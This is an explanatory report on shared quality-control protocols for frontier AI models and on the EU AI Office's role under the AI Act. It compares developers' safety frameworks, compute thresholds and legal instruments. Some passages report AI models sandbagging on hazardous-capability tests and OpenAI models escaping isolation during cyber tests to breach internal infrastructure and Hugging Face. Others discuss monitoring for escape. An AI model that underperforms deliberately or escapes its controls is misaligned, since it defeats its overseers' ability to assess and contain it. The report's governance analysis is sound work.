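# Shared quality-control protocols for frontier AI and the role of the EU AI Office

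## What quality control means for a frontier AI model, and what the EU AI Office does

Quality control is the practice of checking a product against a written specification before it reaches a customer. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have done this for generations. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, started recently and do not yet agree on what to check or what counts as a pass. In the European Union, the AI Office is responsible for working out common procedures with these developers and then enforcing them. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and works under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The closest thing to a shared procedure so far is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they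 comply with the Act.

Engineers distinguish quality control from quality assurance and quality management. Quality assurance checks the process, such as whether staff followed the written method and whether the instruments were calibrated. Quality management is the organisation around both, including who answers for quality and who has the authority to stop a release. Success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others, because a factory with excellent procedures can still ship a bad batch, and a good inspector can make up for a badly run factory for a while.

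### The five parts of a protocol

Take a tablet with 500 milligrams of active ingredient on the label. A protocol for checking it has five parts:

- **Specification:** the property that matters and its target, here 500 milligrams of active content.
- **Measurement:** a laboratory assay of tablets from each batch, by a written method that another laboratory could repeat.
- **Tolerance:** how far the result may stray, say 5 percent either way, so anything from 475 to 525 milligrams passes.
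- **Record:** the result, with the batch number, the date, the instrument and the analyst's name.
- **Corrective action:** what the manufacturer does about a failure, such as holding the batch, finding the cause and recalling whatever has already shipped.

This works because the tablet has a known use, a milligram is the same in every laboratory, and the tablet changes little between the factory and the patient. A frontier model has none of these three advantages.

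The first difficulty is writing the specification. The legal definition, which appears beside the text of Article 55 of the Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list all the uses of such a model. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) ask developers to identify the uses, misuses and abuses that they can reasonably foresee, from mass disinformation to help with weapons. For the gravest risks, some developers instead specify what a model must not be able to do without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping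 people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This kind of specification is usable, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

Measurement is harder still. The Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. The result is specific to those novices, that task and that setup. The same model may pass a test it previously failed if it has a better prompt, a web browser or a hundred attempts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most advanced models, reflects this point. Its signatories recognise that an assessment should cover, as far as they can foresee, the software into which others may build the model and the computing power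 available while it runs.

A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a low assay result, since the testers may have failed to bring out the ability. Barrett and colleagues also raise the possibility of sandbagging, which has no counterpart in pharmacy and occurs when a model underperforms during a test of hazardous capabilities.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale where every unit represents the same amount, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. If Lewis is right, a tolerance of "5 percent either way" means little for a model, because five points on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may be a trivial difference in one part of the scale and a large one in another.

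Under the Code, each company sets its own tolerance in the first instance. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. In it, the company describes and justifies its criteria for acceptable risk, including "systemic risk tiers", defined levels of risk that determine which safeguards a model needs. The pharmaceutical equivalent would be to let each manufacturer choose its own limits for active content and justify them to the regulator. The arrangement is more reasonable than this comparison suggests, because no pharmacopoeia of AI risk exists from which to copy the limits. Barrett and colleagues quote advice from NIST, the US standards institute, that development and deployment should cease where catastrophic risks are present until developers can manage them. The principle is clear enough, but it doesn't give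 testers a numerical limit to test against.

Keeping records is mostly easy for a tablet, because the analyst knows beforehand what to write down. It is harder for an AI model, because people investigating an incident need information that somebody had to save before anyone knew it mattered. The Commission's chapter notes that this information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident, so signatories need logging in place beforehand. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to track important risks that they cannot yet measure.

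Corrective action differs most of all, because release does not end the inspection. Users discover abilities that the testers missed. The developer itself changes the model, or connects it to new tools. Signatories of the Code therefore commit to a loop:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

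They run the full loop at least before a model goes on the market, and again under conditions that the Code defines. In between, they monitor the model in use and run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as after a set period, at a certain stage of development or when more users get access. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

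Compared with the tablet protocol, the Code is mostly quality assurance with some quality management. It gives much more guidance on how a company should reach a decision than on what result a model must achieve. This is probably unavoidable while nobody can state the equivalent of 475 to 525 milligrams for a model. As a result, two companies could both follow the procedure faithfully and reach different verdicts on similar models.

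### Which models the law covers

The Act's strictest duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which is roughly its term for a frontier model. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its enforcement notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists examples including cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, large-scale manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving nuclear material or chemical and biological agents.

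*EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic.) The second is to be designated by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions, includes the criteria for designation, such as the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The AI Office uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations together with an ability to generate language, images or video, to decide whether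 a model is general-purpose at all.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market. The assumption matters because a procedure that is reasonable for a dozen very rich companies could be absurd for two hundred ordinary ones. When the Act passed, a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on something other than computing power.

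The chairs feared that a compute threshold would cover too many models. More recent evidence suggests that it could also miss capable ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on model training at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records, and that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so the same amount of compute produces a stronger model each year.

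The figure of 10^26 is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model below it may still fall under the European presumption. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that the largest Claude models may well have used more. But the post itself quotes Anthropic as having used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases, even counting the later stages of training. If the trend continues, a frontier model will eventually fall below 10^25.

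Both errors occur because the threshold counts the operations used to train a model, while the law is meant to address the model's capabilities. Raising the threshold would exempt models behind the frontier but also miss more efficient frontier models, while lowering it would do the reverse. Anthropic favors a lower threshold, at least for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26, which Anthropic had called a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'.

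There is also no obvious number to replace compute. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan, discussing how laboratories might pace themselves rather than how the EU should classify models, prefers a combination of measures that includes tests of the finished model and of its ability to escape monitoring.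 Relying on such tests raises the measurement problem again. Compute remains a threshold largely because a company can calculate it in advance and without dispute. It is best seen as a first filter, since the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses.

### What providers must do

Four duties fall on every provider of a general-purpose model under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider must:

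- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

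Article 53 also lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating the computing resources and energy used in training, so that the figures in the technical documentation are comparable and verifiable. Computing resources and energy are physical quantities, like the amount of active ingredient in a tablet.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that the provider has such a model.

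Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A drug manufacturer can find standard tests for a tablet in the pharmacopoeia, but most of the equivalent protocols for frontier models have not yet been written. Until a formal European standard exists, following the Code is one accepted way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

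### The AI Office's two roles

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) put it in the department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, and every mention of the Office in the AI Act legally means the Commission. The same decision tasked the Office with supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI. The Office therefore supervises AI companies from within a department that also aims to help the European AI industry grow.

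The Office helps make the rules for the most advanced models and supervises their providers. It helps the Commission prepare guidance and requests for technical standards, facilitates codes of practice and develops supporting tools, including the "standardised protocols and best practices" named in the decision. It also sets up forums where providers can work together on best practice, within the limits of competition law. As a supervisor, it monitors how providers apply the rules, builds methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates possible infringements. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it can also ask a provider to take corrective action, which is the last of the five parts of a protocol.

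There is a good case for the Office doing both jobs. Its compliance work gives it access to several competing companies' risk assessments, which would help it draft a common procedure. The drawbacks are that the Office depends on the companies' technical knowledge to write rules it must later enforce against them, and that a company may speak less freely in a forum whose host can investigate it.

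### Timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission has applied it in stages. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have bound providers since 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code appeared, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then a company can offer an older model that does not yet meet the rules alongside a newer one that must.

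## Taking stock of developers' safety practices and where they conflict

The Code lets each company justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office has no single document that sets out what the industry considers safe. It has to work out the industry's norms from what companies write and do. A norm is a practice that most developers follow and expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. Published policies are only a starting point, because a company can easily write a rule that it never has to follow.

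A more reliable method is to pick one risk and ask the same questions about every company's framework: what moves a model into a higher risk tier, how the company tests for that, what safeguards follow, who decides, and whether a competitor's conduct can change the answer. The harder step is then to find a case where following the rule would have put the company at a disadvantage, and see what the company did.

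Public frameworks leave out some of what the Office needs. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a company also decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

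The frameworks are not compliance documents either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, and separate documents cover any differing legal requirements. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported two days before enforcement began that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the Code. An official who compared only the well-known public policies would miss part of what each company has promised.

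### Two companies' rules on cyber offence

Cyber offence is a good risk to compare because it became a practical problem for developers in 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers for it, High and Critical. Anthropic's policy instead sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and automated research, none of which singles out cyber offence.

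| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a higher tier? | High: the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: it can, without human help, exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. | No trigger specific to cyber offence in the thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. |
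| How does the company test for it? | Automated tests with indicative scores chosen in advance, then expert investigation where needed. | Few details in advance. The developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low. |
| What safeguards follow? | High: security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. | Those that the argument for safety needs, with the overall risk set out in a published Risk Report. |
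| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the decision. | Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and approves the choice of reviewers. |
| Can a competitor's conduct change the answer? | Yes. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. | Yes. Anthropic takes on extra commitments if it is confident that rivals are doing the same. |

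OpenAI specifies in advance what it will do in response to a given cyber result. Anthropic relies on an argument about overall risk, which leaves more room for good judgement but also for bad arguments. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, warning that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

### OpenAI's first use of its Critical tier

OpenAI has since had to apply its top cyber tier, and the rule for that tier was unfinished. In April 2025, the company promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. It had not yet specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

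According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, some of its models were then running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests when they escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

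OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, might meet the Critical threshold. It announced this on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and said the same day that it was rewriting the framework.

According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused only some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted its large training run. Four days later it declared Astra its first Critical model and judged the safeguards it had built in the meantime sufficient for release.

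The evidence for the Critical label was strong. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where attackers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but OpenAI did not announce a pass mark with the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5 percent was enough.

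The episode counts partly in the framework's favour, because OpenAI delayed an important model to follow a rule it had written for itself and lost weeks of frontier training as a result. But it also worked out what the rule required while the model was waiting, and then judged its own compliance. A drug maker that set its limits after seeing the assay results would have trouble convincing an inspector. In OpenAI's defence, it is hard to see how anyone could have written a good standard in April 2025 for an ability that no model yet had.

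### Agreement in form, disagreement in substance

The frameworks resemble one another partly because the companies read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In the process they share, a developer defines a dangerous capability, looks for it, adds safeguards and writes a report that senior people use to make a decision. This process is probably already a norm among these developers.

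The developers differ much more in the details, starting with the scale of harm they address. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic generally reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For new chemical and biological weapons, it means events at least as bad as COVID-19.

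OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly worded but different thresholds for models that help beginners with weapons. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it enables people with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat, while Anthropic's requires that it significantly help them create or obtain such a weapon and also deploy it. A model that could explain how to produce a weapon but couldn't help with deploying it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

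Both companies also consider how much a model adds to what people could do without it, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a beginner using the model with one using the tools of 2021. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a team succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2021 tools, 12 percent with 2023 models and 20 percent with the new model. The new model adds 15 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but 8 over the 2023 baseline.

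Developers' practices differ most on AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical tier begins with a superhuman research agent, or when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts several months. Anthropic's threshold is met when the rate of progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the doubling, or when models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. The two companies measure speed somewhat differently, but a company whose rate of progress had tripled through automation would pass Anthropic's threshold and, on that evidence alone, fall short of OpenAI's Critical tier. Reaching the Critical tier requires OpenAI to stop until it has specified safeguards, whereas reaching Anthropic's threshold leads to a programme of security research, logging and alignment tests, together with outside review.

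The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, found the same pattern among providers more widely. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It adds that companies mostly test the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to versions for trusted users, which may have fewer restrictions. OpenAI's benchmark results for Astra come from such a trusted-user version, so they do not describe the default product.

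Monitoring models inside the company before release may be becoming a substantive norm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the increased scrutiny of OpenAI and other laboratories to incidents in which models escaped during testing. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Constantin, the system samples every token (the small units of text a model processes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

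OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power it needs, which a competitor can avoid by skipping the monitoring.

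### What older industries have that AI developers lack

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier AI with established risk management. This can reveal practices that all AI companies lack, which comparing the companies only with one another would miss. The paper follows the process in ISO 31000, the general international standard for managing risk, from planning through identifying, analysing and evaluating risks to reducing them. For each stage, it reviews the literature, describes what the stage demands and what developers do now, and lists the unsolved problems. For the content, it gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide on product safety, because that guide defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, whereas ISO 31000 covers anything that might affect an organisation's objectives.

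Most existing AI standards predate frontier models and suit systems with a narrow purpose. A safety engineer begins by writing down what a product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier AI are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Some developers publish "model cards" or "system cards" describing a model's intended uses and limits, but the practice is uneven.

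In an earlier study, Ziosi and others (2025) compared frontier AI practices with mature standards in healthcare and other sectors, and also found gaps in standards and guidance. Other researchers have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI.

The 2026 paper also sorts problems by cause: scientists disagree about the answer, AI practice clashes with established risk management, or companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. This classification is the part of the paper that the AI Office could use most directly. The missing lists of misuse scenarios seem to be at least partly a failure to act, and a common protocol could require such lists straight away. A protocol cannot settle a scientific disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. At most, it can set out how companies should act while the disagreement lasts. The number of problems listed in an area should not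 be treated as a score, because Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area with few may simply be one that researchers do not yet understand well enough to describe.

### Marginal-risk clauses

In established risk management, a company reduces a risk until it is acceptable. A marginal-risk clause makes the required effort depend on what a competitor does. It works as follows:

1. A developer finds that its model has reached a tier that calls for strong safeguards.
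2. A competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards.
3. The developer reasons that its own safeguards now prevent less harm, since attackers can use the competitor's model.
4. It lowers its safeguards.

OpenAI attaches conditions to the last step. It must rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

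Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A competitor's carelessness can therefore influence the result, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this routine judgement publicly.

The danger is easiest to see with two companies, A and B, that both sell a model with dangerous cyber abilities. Suppose each would like both to keep strong safeguards, but if only one weakens its safeguards, it will win customers because its model will be cheaper to run and refuse fewer legitimate requests. The numbers show how each company ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

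| | B keeps its safeguards | B weakens its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A weakens its safeguards** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by weakening its own, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B weakens its safeguards, A still does better by weakening its own, because it gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both companies weaken their safeguards and get 2 each, although both would have preferred 3. The ranking is an assumption. A company that expected large fines after weakening alone might put that outcome below 3, and it would then have no reason to weaken its safeguards while the other company kept its own.

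A marginal-risk clause can help here. If A has announced that it will weaken its safeguards if B does, B can expect only a 2 from weakening its own, instead of a 4, and so has a reason to keep them. But this depends on each company seeing accurately what the other is doing, and they have no common scale for comparing their safeguards.

Suppose companies A and B both start at 10 on a scale of protection. B redesigns its safeguards, and A's testers score the new version at 7, although B's own testers still score it at 10. A responds by lowering its own protection to 8. B's testers, using a different method, score A's new safeguards at 6, so B lowers its protection to 7. Each company has obeyed its clause and believes it is still more protective than the other, as OpenAI's condition demands, but both now offer less protection than either wanted.

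The argument for such clauses is that a company does little to reduce total risk by refusing help that an attacker can get from a competitor, and mostly inconveniences its honest users. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

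This reasoning is much stronger for some risks than for others. With misuse, a competitor's model can partly replace a company's own, because attackers may well switch between models, though some will only ever try the product they already use. But a competitor's carelessness does not make a company's own model less likely to break out of a test. If a competitor had run its tests carelessly in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face would have been no safer from OpenAI's models, and a second such accident would have been possible. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the bad cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition has been met.

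On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed the clauses with the Signatory Taskforce, the group of companies that have signed all or part of the Code. According to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, the Office believes companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

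How much this restrains anyone depends on what "exceptional" means. Several companies may soon have models with dangerous cyber abilities, and a risky release by one of them would then no longer be exceptional. The scope of the clauses is also a little unclear. That account describes them as covering a provider that considers *advancing a model's capabilities* in response to competitors, while CADE's second report, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, describes a provider that considers *changing its safety approach*. Developing a stronger model and lowering the safeguards on an existing one are different decisions, and a common protocol would need a rule for each.

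### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic has gone further than adding a clause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic (2026) replaced that structure in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

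The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations if other developers do not. It publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap as goals on which it will grade its progress, but says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. It also publishes the Risk Reports, which explain how its models' capabilities, the main threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether it believes the benefits justify the risk.

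Anthropic's stated reason was the problem in the payoff table. Its earlier promise had applied whether or not other developers did the same, and the company came to believe that being the only one to keep it could leave the world less safe. It also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment in anticipation of competitive pressure.

Measurement problems may also have played a part, because a promise to pause at a threshold is less useful if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported in its version history that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked.

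Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That doesn't answer the objection, because competitors, customers and regulators can't rely on Anthropic's freedom to pause as they could on a duty to do so.

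Anthropic could be caught breaking its old policy because the policy contained a date and a number. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish a safety buffer that the policy required. Both lapses were small. In the terms of the tablet protocol, Anthropic has since improved the record but given up an automatic corrective action. It has partly made up for that loss with outside scrutiny, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its powers over reviews of the Risk Reports in April 2026.

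Anthropic and OpenAI now both consider competitors' conduct when deciding how strict to be, but they have opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its stricter safeguards unless it can confirm that a competitor has acted badly, whereas Anthropic follows its stricter recommendations only if it can be confident that competitors are acting well. With perfect information, the two approaches might have much the same result. But companies are usually unsure what their competitors are doing, and in that case only OpenAI's default keeps the stricter rule in force.

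Both companies say they want someone else to solve the coordination problem. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough. OpenAI has called for laboratories to act collectively while governments change their incentives. Anthropic's argument for dropping its unilateral commitment is therefore also a good argument for a common protocol with a supervisor.

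### Voluntary pledges

Companies could in principle coordinate through pledges instead, and they have signed several. A useful test of each pledge is whether it contains a measurable duty, meaning one that an outsider could check whether the company has fulfilled.

In the Seoul commitments, made at an AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Anyone could check whether they did. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company set its own thresholds and could therefore decide how strict its promise was. Anthropic's later refusal to commit unilaterally is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise.

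The Frontier Model Forum has concentrated on technical guidance. Ziosi and colleagues describe this guidance as specific and easy to update, which is an advantage because tests go out of date within months. However, even specific guidance may not require developers to run the tests it describes.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, available in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more ambitious. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment comes close to a measurable duty because an inspector could ask to see the mechanism, but the text does not specify how quickly it must work or how anyone should test it. Support for independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate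 and proportionate to the risk", so a company could easily decline.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. This would help address the differences in methods and baselines that make current results hard to compare. Compliance can be measured once someone has defined the format and set a date.

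Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration has no shared risk limits, and reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that it is too weak. Google and Meta did not sign. Sources disagree on who did. The Dutch government names nine countries and nine companies, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in December 2026. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which had stayed out of the Paris Call a month earlier. The foundation describes the aim as "a human-centred approach to the development and application"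 of AI, a phrase too vague to use as a pass-or-fail test for a model.

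## Choosing the legal form of a shared standard

A company that breaks a pledge such as the Paris Call risks only its reputation. The AI Act offers five ways to write down a common procedure more formally, but none is simultaneously quick to write, binding on every developer and available today.

The Code is one of five legal forms a shared standard could take. Another is guidelines, in which the Commission explains how it reads the law. A third is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If that process fails, the Commission can write a substitute, called a common specification. It can also set common rules in an implementing act, which fills in the details of an EU law. Common specifications are themselves implementing acts, and in both cases a committee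 of national governments votes on the draft.

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording of the rules this comparison relies on.

| Instrument | Who writes it? | How long does it take? | Whom does it bind? | What is the legal benefit? | How does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process that the AI Office organises | Less than a year from the Act's entry into force for the present Code | Companies that sign, which may withdraw | A way to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists | The AI Office reviews it at least every two years and invites signatories to sign the new text |
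| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Roughly a year, judging by the deadlines in the 2026 amendments | No company | Advance notice of how the Commission interprets the law | The Commission issues a new version |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European standards bodies | About three years and five months for the first one under the Act | Nobody, since its use is voluntary | Presumption of conformity | The standards body writes a new edition, which the Commission must cite again |
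| Common specification | The Commission, after consulting an advisory forum | No fixed period, but a request for a standard must fail first | Providers must follow it or justify an equivalent solution | Presumption of conformity | The Commission amends it, and repeals it where a harmonised standard covers the same ground |
| Implementing act with common rules | The Commission | No fixed period, but the Code must first be missing or inadequate | Every provider with duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Certainty about what the duties involve | The Commission amends it by the same procedure |

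### Presumption of conformity

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give companies that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that they meet the obligations the standard covers. Article 41 extends this presumption to common specifications. Signing the Code does not give a company the presumption. A provider that follows a code of practice gets the weaker right to rely on it to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published".

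The European Union clarified the legal status of codes of practice in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. A recital in the new law, part of the explanatory text that precedes the rules, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity.

Suppose a harmonised standard describes how to attack a model in testing, and a company follows it exactly. If the AI Office later suspects that the testing fell short of Article 55, it starts by assuming the company complied and has to show otherwise. A company that followed the Code instead presents its adherence as evidence of compliance, and the Commission decides whether that is good enough.

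The gap is smaller in everyday supervision. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and to trust them more because they are open about their measures. If a signatory had not implemented everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help. Companies can plan around these assurances, but a presumption written into the law would protect them better in court.

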